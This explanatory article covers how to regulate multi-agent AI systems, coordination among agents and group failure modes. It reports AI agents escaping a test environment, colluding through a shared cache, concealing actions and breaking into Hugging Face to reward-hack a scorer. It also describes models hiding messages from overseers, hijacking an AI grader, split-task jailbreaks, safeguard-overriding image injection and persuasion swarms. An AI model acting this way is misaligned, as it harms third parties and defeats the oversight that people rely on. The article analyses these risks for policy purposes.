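# Regulating multi-agent AI systems and coordinated AI activity

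## What is a multi-agent AI system, and when is its activity coordinated?

A multi-agent AI system is a set of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. One company may run all of them, or they may belong to people who don't know each other and interact on a marketplace or a social network. These systems pose a problem for regulators because the agents can together cause some harms, such as pushing up a price or overloading a service, even when each one does what its owner wanted and passes every test on its own. Anyone writing rules to prevent such harms has to know who controls which part of the system, and how to tell agents that act together from agents that merely act alike.

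### From one agent to several

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, today usually a large language model, that works in a loop. It plans a step towards its task, acts through software tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result, and repeats until the task is done. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, treat the loop as the dividing line: a chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent. Around the model sits ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back. It can also halt the loop until a person approves the next step, so a limit on what an agent may do need not sit in the model at all. (Words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe behaviour here. They do not imply that an agent understands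 or intends anything as a person would.)

Two agents form a multi-agent system when something links them, such as a message or a file that one writes and the other reads. Copies of the same agent count as separate agents because each runs with its own record of the task so far.

Buying and selling gives an everyday example. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the AI company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Each of 69 employees told an agent what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking their humans for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent asked $75 for a folding bike in need of repair, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In a parallel run, with a weaker model on the selling side, the same bike went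 to the same buyer for $38. Each price resulted from the interaction between the two agents.

### Who governs the agents

Anthropic ran every agent in that market, although the agents bargained on behalf of 69 people. In ordinary commerce, different firms would run the buyer's agent and the seller's agent, and any one firm would control far less of the market. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

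Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. A firm with a group of agents on its internal help desk sets their goals and permissions, controls the network they share, reads their logs and can switch any of them off. Buying the agents from a vendor doesn't change the tier, because the firm and vendor then deploy one agent jointly. The firm cannot work out how the group will behave by testing each agent separately. It can also misjudge which tier it is in. For example, a company that designs a customer-service agent for human callers leaves singular governance as soon as a customer sends an agent instead.

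Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. Each operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets agents running and could stop them, still controls its own agents. It cannot inspect how other operators built theirs, and it sees their logs only if the agreement provides for that. It also cannot undo a deal alone. If its agent commits to the wrong purchase, the operator has to start a dispute or ask the seller to cancel, and both happen at human speed. This arrangement already exists in part. The company Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set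 limits, though as of August 2026 the suppliers' side was still human.

*Open environments* have no common authority. An agent on the open web may meet a counterparty and be unable to check who owns it, what its incentives are, or whether it is a person or a machine. The operator controls its own agent's tools, spending and choice of counterparties, and can adopt voluntary standards and deal only with agents that meet them. But it cannot compel anyone else's agent to identify itself, and no one has the authority to shut down all the agents if something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues conclude that the most reliable approach is to assume any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it looks at first.

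This classification doesn't depend on the number of agents. Ten thousand agents in one firm's data centre fall under singular governance, while two agents that belong to strangers may be in the open. An operator's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy, so even a small firm with a modest agent can be in the hardest tier.

### Acting together and acting alike

Agents in a multi-agent system affect one another by definition, but that alone does not make their activity coordinated. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) uses organisation theorists Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston's definition of coordination as managing interdependencies between activities in pursuit of a goal. For example, one activity may need another's output, or two may draw on the same resource or have to happen at related times. The definition does not depend on what each party privately wants or imply wrongdoing, so it covers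 a delivery firm's agents as well as a cartel's.

For regulation, it helps to classify coordination by how it arose. In *directed coordination*, agents act together because an operator told them to. In *emergent coordination*, agents begin to communicate and act together without being told to. In *tacit coordination*, agents settle into matching behaviour by reacting to one another, without communicating. Reid and colleagues instead classify collusion by channel, which can be open discussion, mutual observation or hidden signals. Open discussion could be directed or emergent, depending on whether an operator asked for it, and that difference would presumably matter to a court.

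Agents can behave similarly without coordinating. When thousands of people ask the same model the same question, they get much the same answer, even though their conversations are not linked. To distinguish similarity from coordination, we can imagine removing the supposed link between the agents and consider whether the pattern would persist. Directed coordination should collapse without the instruction, emergent coordination without the channel, and tacit coordination once the agents can no longer see each other's moves, while similarity would persist in all three cases.

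### Four cases

A programmer asks a coding assistant to move a large program to a new database. The assistant's lead agent splits the job among a dozen worker agents that run in parallel. Reid and colleagues found this pattern in commercial coding tools but rarely elsewhere in the organisations they consulted. The workers may never communicate with each other, and the programmer may not know how many there are. This is still directed coordination, because each worker's instructions ultimately come from the programmer's request and from a design that tells the lead agent to delegate. It is also directed coordination when a campaigner gives 500 agents one script and 500 social media accounts. The agents' posts could look just like those of 500 unconnected people who use the same model, and differ only in having a common operator.

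*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear laboratory example of emergent coordination. Four agents were given short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. All four shared the store, but their instructions described it as part of each agent's own workspace and mentioned no other agents. Two of the agents each had half of the same problem. In one run, one of them had to multiply the digit sum of 861298 (34) by a number it did not have, the digit sum of 659838 (39), which only the other agent could compute. Both agents saved their halves, checked the store again, found each other's and submitted 1,326.

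In two independently built versions of the experiment, both partners got the right answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs. When the researchers made each agent's store private and changed nothing else, that fell to 0 of 50 in both versions, so the agents' success depended on sharing the store. Removing the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt also reduced the number of runs in which any agent of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model read another's note, from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. "No one told them to" is therefore a hard condition to apply, because these agents had an instruction to check their workspace again but none to cooperate.

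The experiment also shows that the measured rate of coordination depends heavily on the definition. The looser measure counts any run in which one agent reads a note that another wrote, and the small model GPT-5 nano met it in 45 of 49 runs. The stricter measure requires a joint correct answer, which the model reached in 15. Some of the reads were accidental. In one case, two agents with unrelated problems both saved a result under the name "eighth_term", and one of them opened the other's, noted that it was wrong and ignored it. A statute that forbids or licenses "coordination" without defining it would leave lawyers to argue over whether reading another agent's note is enough.

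Outside the laboratory, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated turned a shared software cache into a message board in July 2026 and used it to organise. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation in which the evaluator METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened under singular governance, where the operator in principle controlled everything. The researchers who ran the arithmetic experiment did not measure whether any agent wrote its note for another agent, so a rule that required intent to communicate would cover the message board but might not cover the notebook.

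The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain-language summary of the Gradient study, illustrates tacit coordination with two firms that sell the same item. One firm's pricing agent raises its price by a dollar, and the other firm's agent independently does the same. The first agent sees that its rival matched the increase and plans another. The agents exchange no messages, and neither firm asked for anything beyond a good margin. If neither agent could see the other's price, the increases should stop. If both prices rose only because the wholesale cost did, hiding them would change nothing, and the parallel rise would be similarity rather than coordination.

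AI agents often give the same answer even when nothing connects them. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to name any city, colour, flower and so on across 12 topics, 50 times each. With no reason to match, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. Pairings across all the models still agreed in 36% of cases, so buying from different providers reduces the sameness without removing it. A regulator who took matching output as proof of coordination would therefore wrongly flag many unconnected agents.

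The researchers then offered a reward for matching another player whose answer the model could not see. Agreement rose to 72% between copies of a model and 31% between people. When asked for any positive number, the models chose 1 in 5.8% of their answers without the reward and 78.8% with it, because they were now choosing answers the other player was likely to give. This is closest to directed coordination, since the prompt asked for a match. It was not tacit coordination in the sense used here, because each game had a single round and the players had no earlier answers to react to. When the prompt asked for different answers, copies of one model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

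Similar agents can also do damage without coordinating at all. Suppose 100 agents share a service with room for 60. If each decides at random whether to use it, with a probability of 60%, demand will stay around 60. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) points out that agents who reason in the same way from the same history make similar choices, and so overload the service. Reid and colleagues describe a market version, in which one energy retailer lowers its price slightly and many household agents switch to it at once. The retailer responds to the surge by raising its price, and they all leave for the next retailer. This is close to tacit coordination, since the agents' own switching changes the price they respond to. But each would make the same switch if it were the only customer, so it is fair to call this similarity, which a ban on coordination would not cover.

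### Whom a rule can bind

Any rule has to bind a person or organization, because agents cannot pay fines. If a furniture maker's buying agent deals with timber merchants' agents on an online marketplace, for example, at least six kinds of party influence the outcome.

| Party | Part in the system | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains the model and offers it to others | What the model refuses to do; who gets access |
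| System developer | Joins the model to tools, memory and instructions | Which tools the agent has; whether agents share a store |
| Deployer | The furniture maker, which puts the agent to work | Goals, spending limits, how many agents run |
| Platform | The marketplace where different operators' agents meet | Terms of entry, account rules, message formats |
| Infrastructure host | Supplies the machines, storage and network | Access to computing power; separation between customers; logs |
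| Individual user | Runs an agent privately, or has one act on their behalf | The request and the permissions |

One company can hold several of these roles. In Project Deal, Anthropic was model provider, system developer and deployer at once, and the market ran on Slack, a workplace messaging platform. EU law divides the roles differently. A "provider" puts an AI model or system on the market, which can cover the first two rows, and a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A hobbyist who runs an agent on the web from a home computer is therefore an operator but not a deployer. Reid and colleagues note that such users have no risk or compliance department to review their plans, so they can approve them themselves.

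## What can go wrong when many agents interact?

Groups of agents can fail in different ways, and a rule that prevents one failure may do nothing about another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report by 44 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether they have the same goal. Agents *miscoordinate* when they share a goal but still fail to cooperate. They are in *conflict* when their goals partly differ and they fail to cooperate. They *collude* when they cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as in a market.

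### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on different traffic rules. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two shared a road, each followed its own rule, and they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers created the mismatch deliberately, and they expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. The risk remains where agents have no time to communicate or don't detect a need to coordinate.

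Conflict is harder to fix, because the agents' owners want different things. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that leaves someone worse off than necessary without making anyone else better off. An AI assistant could cause a small conflict by booking a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. For experimental evidence, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models fish a shared lake, graze a common pasture or manage pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource going in only 54% of runs. When one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more, until the resource collapsed.

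Researchers have already found signs of collusion in real markets, for instance in German petrol prices after filling stations adopted pricing algorithms. Collusion could also defeat a safety measure, because many proposals for controlling advanced AI have one model check another's work, and they fail if the two collude. In an experiment the report describes, Motwani and colleagues told one model to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would miss it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. These figures measure ability rather than inclination, since the models were told to hide the messages. Both models are also several generations old, so we can infer little about today's agents from these results.

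### Seven conditions that make failure likelier

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. They warn that the factors overlap and the list is incomplete. The examples below come from their report.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something another needs, and gains by hiding or distorting it | A trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
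| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters how the whole group behaves | News articles lose accuracy as a model rewrites them again and again |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour agents with harmful traits | Over simulated generations, cooperation stayed at 80–90% among Claude agents but started near 70% and fell among GPT-4 agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another set off feedback loops | Two pricing bots on Amazon pushed a biology textbook to $24 million; trading algorithms worsened the 2010 Flash Crash |
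| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot rely on each other's promises, or cannot back out of their own threats | The Soviet Perimeter system was to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | The group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules' properties and synthesising them could together design a dangerous chemical |
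| Multi-agent security | Large groups give attackers new methods and new targets | An attacker splits a forbidden task between two models |

The last example shows why testing models one at a time can mislead. Jones and colleagues paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that had fewer restraints. The attacker gave the hard but innocent-looking parts of a task to the first model and the easy but harmful parts to the second. When asked to produce vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The weaker model, a version of Llama 2, was already unsafe because someone had broken its safeguards, but testing either model alone would still have greatly understated what the attacker could do with both.

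The evidence for the seven factors is uneven. Neither the Amazon bots nor Perimeter involved advanced AI, and the chemistry example is a conjecture. Emergent agency is the only factor for which Hammond and colleagues offered no separate case study. In February 2025, they knew of no examples among advanced AI agents, and no examples of any kind that posed an obvious risk. OpenAI's agents provided a possible example 17 months later.

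### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Ordinary mistakes can also grow as they move through a group. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and answered the questions from each new version. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the surviving facts, which an editor comparing it with the previous version might well let through.

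Those errors were accidental, but Hammond and colleagues also describe a deliberate attack, in which Gu and colleagues planted one malicious image in a simulated network of up to a million agents. The image carried instructions that overrode the agents' safeguards, and agents passed it on in their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if every infected agent infects one more in each round, the number infected doubles each round and reaches a million within 20 rounds.

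*The Inverse-Wisdom Law* (2026) reports that in groups of closely related models where one agent merges the others' answers, adding agents made wrong answers more stable instead of correcting them. "Law" is a strong word for this, but the result fits what Ballestero and colleagues found about copies of a model giving the same answer. An additional agent helps only when it makes different mistakes from the others. The paper's remedy is to give the merging agent a different architecture from the rest.

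Reid and colleagues add two reasons why experience with human staff is a poor guide to the risks of multi-agent systems. When a company runs many instances of one agent design, they all share any flaw in it, whereas employees have different weaknesses. Agents also work at machine speed, so a failure can spread through the system before a person has time to intervene.

### The attack on Hugging Face

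In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research prototype led the effort, and the other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. The agents escaped their test environment, shared information with one another and hid some of what they did.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article, gives a timeline of the breach. The activity that led to it began in May. The main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible,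 and it said so publicly the next day.

The first accounts of the Hugging Face hack described one or two agents. In August, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that an independent review by METR had found about 700, which attacked over six days. The wider group of 1,200 agents in contact with one another had sent about 70,000 messages, according to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Some press accounts have merged the two counts. For example, *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 bots hacked Hugging Face. About 500 of those agents exchanged messages but did not join the attack. A law on coordinated attacks would have to specify whether it covers agents that communicate with the group without attacking.

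The agents obtained data from Hugging Face and breached several other services along the way. Wright quotes the technology commentator Carmi Levy, who called events so far "fairly benign" and said that no one's systems were really being broken into. The claim about break-ins is hard to reconcile with Forlini's account of hundreds of agents extracting data and trying to get deeper access. Levy's view that the harm was limited is better supported, since Forlini reports no destroyed data and no harm to Hugging Face's users.

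OpenAI missed several warnings. It reported that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training" and conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Its monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. Other OpenAI agents had already exchanged tactics on a public German wiki during May and June, according to an investigation cited in *Flag Game* (2026), a paper on how beliefs spread through groups of agents.

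The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked. According to METR and Redwood, they had quickly found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, but they still needed the scorer to accept those answers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model finds a way to score well that its trainers never intended. The experts who built ExploitGym suspected that a few of its problems had no solution, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI had also allowed the models far more reasoning than its customers get.

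METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, which is unusually good evidence. But OpenAI commissioned their review and limited it to 7–13 July, so the account of what came before and after comes largely from OpenAI's own report.

### Can a group of safe agents be unsafe?

Many commentators took the incident as proof that groups of agents need their own kind of oversight. Baronchelli (2026), in *AI: the swarm is here*, argued that the agents had needed no commander who could see the whole operation, because their exchanges made each agent's discoveries available to all of them. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggested that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. In a later essay, *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli called the usual safety question, whether a single model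 behaves well, "the wrong size" for a world where agents with different owners interact every day.

The general argument predates the incident. Reid and colleagues argue that some failures can occur only when there are at least two agents, that others have no single faulty agent for an investigator to find and fix, and that a fault that would be minor in one agent can grow as others act on it. Hammond and colleagues go further, arguing that agents can produce a disaster together even when they serve their owners faithfully and have almost identical goals.

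Suppose ten firms each have an agent fishing the same lake. An extra tonne earns a firm $100 today and costs the ten firms $300 in future catches, or $30 each. An agent that serves its own firm takes the extra tonne, because the firm comes out $70 ahead. When all ten agents do this, each firm gains $100 and loses $300, leaving it $200 worse off. Training the agents to be more obedient would not help, because each one already did what its owner would have wanted.

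Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, also use a fishing example, in which a hundred boats hear that whales are near. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They define *unruly swarms* as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately, that is, by training each to act on human values. They expect such swarms because a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned as a group, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents.

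The boat story supports only the second reason, because the whales would have been safe if the ten captains who ignored the warning had acted like the other ninety. It does show how bad agents can put good ones at a disadvantage, which matters wherever strangers' agents interact. The lake and emergency vehicle examples are better evidence for the first reason, because nobody in them breaks a rule.

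The July incident resembles the boats more than the lake. A commenter in the online forum thread *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* objects to treating it as a group failure at all. The commenter argues that each attacker cared more about reaching the goal than about obeying the law or avoiding damage, and that no group dynamic is needed to explain what they did. On this view, the first step is to fix the individual agent.

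Much of this is right. Breaking into another company's servers is wrong whether one agent does it or 700 do, and there would have been no attack if the agents had refused. The models were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI was in charge of the whole system, so a truly isolated test environment would have protected Hugging Face however badly the agents behaved.

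The claim that there was no group dynamic is weaker. *Flag Game* cites an independent investigation that named unintended social interaction between the agents as a key driver of the attack. A few agents expressed ethical hesitation, but it rarely changed what they did. The 700 agents joined over several days, and after one found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. The toy model in *Flag Game* suggests one way this could happen. Each agent sees only a crop of an image, and an agent whose crop contains nothing useful can rely only on its peers. The paper compares such agents to those that OpenAI had given impossible tasks.

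Both sides may be partly right. The individual agents were willing to break in, and communication probably turned that willingness into an attack by hundreds of them. Settling the question would require running the same agents on the same tasks with no way to communicate, and counting how many attacked. The answer would matter for testing because an agent working alone on an impossible problem might simply fail without attacking, and its developer would then judge it safe.

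Better training of individual agents could prevent any failure in which an agent does something that would be wrong for it to do alone. Hammond and colleagues found a small example when they trained a model on made-up documents about tricking AI graders and then asked it to write film reviews. It tried to hijack the scoring in 4% of cases when told that another model would score the reviews, but never when told that a person would. Better training would only partly solve the decay of the news articles. Perfect rewriters would lose nothing, but a regulator can't demand perfection, and an error rate that is tolerable in one rewrite ruined the articles after eight.

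Other failures fall into three groups. In the first, each agent behaves properly but their combined behavior is harmful, as with the two driving models, the lake, or the household agents that all switch energy retailer at once. In the second, the agents belong to people with conflicting interests, and serving their owners well contributes to the harm. The clearest example is two pricing agents that learn to follow each other's price increases. Containment can't solve either problem, because these agents are meant to interact. The third group arises in open environments, where a careful operator can improve its own agents but can't control the others they encounter.

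### Influence campaigns

An operator may also want the harm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in the journal Science, describe campaigns in which one party uses many AI personas to shift public opinion. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
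3. adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses;
4. operates with minimal human oversight;
5. can deploy across platforms.

The second and third conditions separate these swarms from the older networks of fake accounts that platforms call coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Those networks relied on repetition, with rigid, manually set scripts and schedules, and investigators could often spot them because the accounts behaved too much alike. A swarm could give each persona its own slang, posting rhythm and opinions on other subjects. This coordination is directed, since an operator sets the objective. But Schroeder and colleagues expect agents that adapt locally and check in only occasionally with a central system to blur the line between directed and emergent coordination.

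Their main worry is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and a crowd's judgement is valuable only if its members judge independently. An operator could plant a thousand personas in different communities and make a fringe view look like common ground between left and right, without any single post being false or abusive. A model that refuses to lie or insult might still write "I've started to wonder about this too", which would become deceptive when one operator posted it under a thousand names. Better-behaved models therefore give limited protection, and an operator can remove the safeguards from an openly available model anyway.

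Schroeder and colleagues also warn of harassment that looks spontaneous, made-up chatter that ends up in the training data of future models, and doubts about courts or electoral commissions spread so widely that postponing an election begins to seem reasonable. Exposing the fake accounts might not help, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones.

The article calls its pathways to harm conditional claims, but it also cites evidence of what has already happened. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and in laboratory studies, conversations with language models changed deep-seated beliefs. The article also describes the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few visitors, which suggests that they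 exist mainly to feed the programs that collect text for training AI models. None of these cases, as the article describes them, has all five properties of a malicious swarm. For example, a deepfake has no memory and doesn't adapt to the people who see it, and the Pravda network uses the older method of repeating content.

Everything that depends on the full definition is a forecast, including one operator running thousands of adaptive personas, the false consensus they would create and the damage to elections. The best-measured campaign in the article gives some reason to doubt the size of the predicted effect. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation by hand, which limited its pace and its ability to learn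 from failure, and that changing votes was not its only aim. AI would remove the limits on labour. Whether more of the posts would also reach the other 99% of users depends partly on the platforms, which earn money from the activity that fake accounts generate but stand to lose far more if real users leave.

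## Does the number of agents matter in itself?

A count-based rule applies once an operator runs more than a set number of agents or accounts. It makes sense only if the number itself adds to the harm. A group of agents might put more pressure on a person than one agent, larger groups might behave differently from small ones, or more agents might reach more people. The evidence for these effects varies a good deal.

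### One, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested group pressure directly. They had 94 people discuss whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. Each person talked with one, three or five agents, which took the person's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The researchers scripted the arguments and used the same ones for every group size, so a lone agent presented all of them while three or five agents took turns. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote only short replies to participants' messages. Participants read in the instructions how many AI agents would take part, so they knew they weren't talking with people.

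Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after the agents gave their arguments. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one moved an average of 0.16 points away from it. Based on the published means and spreads, that gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large given that both groups got the same arguments. The difference appeared when the topic was video games but not when it was self-driving cars.

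Five agents did not shift opinion significantly more than one, although people felt significantly more pressure to agree with them. When the agents disagreed with the participant, that pressure averaged 2.94 on a seven-point scale with one agent, 3.85 with three and 3.75 with five, so going from three to five did not increase it. Among people who already agreed with the agents, five agents pushed views 0.58 points further from neutral, compared with 0.13 points for three. But one agent pushed them 0.25 points, which did not differ significantly from either figure, so the effect did not rise steadily with the number of agents.

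Song and colleagues interpret the weaker result at five agents as a backlash. They suggest that unanimous opposition from five agents felt like a threat to people's freedom to decide, and that some hardened their views in response. One participant compared the group to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". However, the researchers didn't measure this resistance, and with only about 30 people in each group, chance could explain the difference between three and five. The written answers also suggest that five agents had more influence than three. When the agents disagreed with them, 37% of people in the five-agent group reported some change of opinion, compared with 29% for three agents and 18% for one.

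Although the arguments stayed constant, the conversation around them varied. Agents in groups praised each other's points, and the agent hosting the discussion sometimes remarked that the others all agreed, which made two participants feel like outsiders. A lone agent can't do any of this, so the experiment measured the effect of a visibly united group, which isn't quite the same as the effect of number alone. Song and colleagues propose a cap on bots per entity, but an operator with three bots could already produce the largest shift they found.

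### Unity and headcount

The levelling-off at three has a precedent in human psychology. In 1951, Solomon Asch asked volunteers to make easy visual judgements after other people in the room had deliberately given the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that conformity reached its full effect with an opposing majority of three. It is less clear whether machines can influence people in the same way. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one robot version of Asch's experiment that found significant conformity and another that did not.

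Two larger experiments from 2026 help separate the effects of a group's size from those of its unity. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by a language model. Participants guessed whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date, then saw the advice and gave a final answer. In two of the three tasks, participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one. On income, for example, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74%. Having five advisers gave no further gain.

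Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect. On the income task with three advisers, when people's first guess differed from the majority's, they switched 84% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44% if it was split. People who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time against a unanimous wrong panel, but 60% of the time when one adviser dissented.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) kept the number of agents at three and varied only how many opposed the participant. Among their 127 participants, constant opposition from all three produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion on factual claims. The effect was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than when the agents came to oppose the participant one at a time. A lone dissenter alongside two supporters produced the smallest changes.

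On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. This does not fit well with the results of Song and colleagues, who found their effect on social issues and no sign that a larger group seemed more informative. Lee and Lee offer some support for the idea of a backlash, because participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their own view. Some also trusted a dissenter more because it seemed independent. An operator could exploit that trust without adding agents, by having one of its agents disagree with the rest.

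Neither experiment repeats the original design with a larger sample. All three studies used five agents or fewer, so a regulator cannot learn from them how fifty or a thousand agents would affect a person's opinions.

### Why many voices from one source mislead

People are often right to treat agreement among advisers as evidence, because the mistakes of independent advisers tend to cancel out. A standard statistical formula gives how much of this benefit is lost when advisers share their mistakes.

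Suppose that n advisers each estimate some quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, v, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of all n estimates then has a variance of (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of k fully independent advisers would have a variance of v / k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent voices:

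k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 agents with a correlation r of 0.5, k is 1,000 / 500.5, or about two. Adding more agents barely raises k, since it can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 3 agents | 5 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.5 is only an illustration. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model agree 58% of the time, but we can't take r from that figure, because r concerns the agents' errors and two agents can also agree by both being right. The formula also assumes that every pair is equally correlated. Still, correlated errors may be one reason Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gained so little from a fourth and fifth adviser, since all the advisers learned from the same 500 examples.

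Song and colleagues make the same point without the mathematics. They argue that anyone can set up many agents on one source of data, so the number of agents that hold an opinion has no bearing on whether it is true. Their participants seem to have understood this, since they did not find larger groups more informative, but they still felt more pressure to agree with them. Telling people that they are dealing with AI agents may therefore correct their view of the evidence without removing the pressure to agree.

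Readers of a social network may not know that one operator runs a thousand accounts. If they treat the accounts as a thousand independent opinions when together they provide only as much evidence as two, they overestimate the evidence 500-fold. If the operator dictates the opinion, the accounts count as one opinion at most. The number of accounts does matter here, but it misleads readers only because the operator hides the common source.

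### What happens in large groups of agents

Agents also influence one another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents could settle on a shared convention without a leader. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 still converged on one name, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 converged at a similar speed.

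The researchers then added agents that always used a rival name, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. In earlier experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for the older Llama 2 70B. The threshold also depended on the name, because groups leaned towards some names even when individual agents had shown no preference. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a weak convention without any committed agents. A fixed number of agents would therefore be a poor proxy for the power to change a group's behaviour.

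De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that size can even work against coordination. Their agents started with random opinions, A or B, and had no reason to prefer either. At each step, one agent saw everyone's current opinion and chose again. If m is the share of agents that favour A minus the share that favour B, the chance of choosing A was close to

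P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. In a group split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 joins the larger side about 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3 about 77%.

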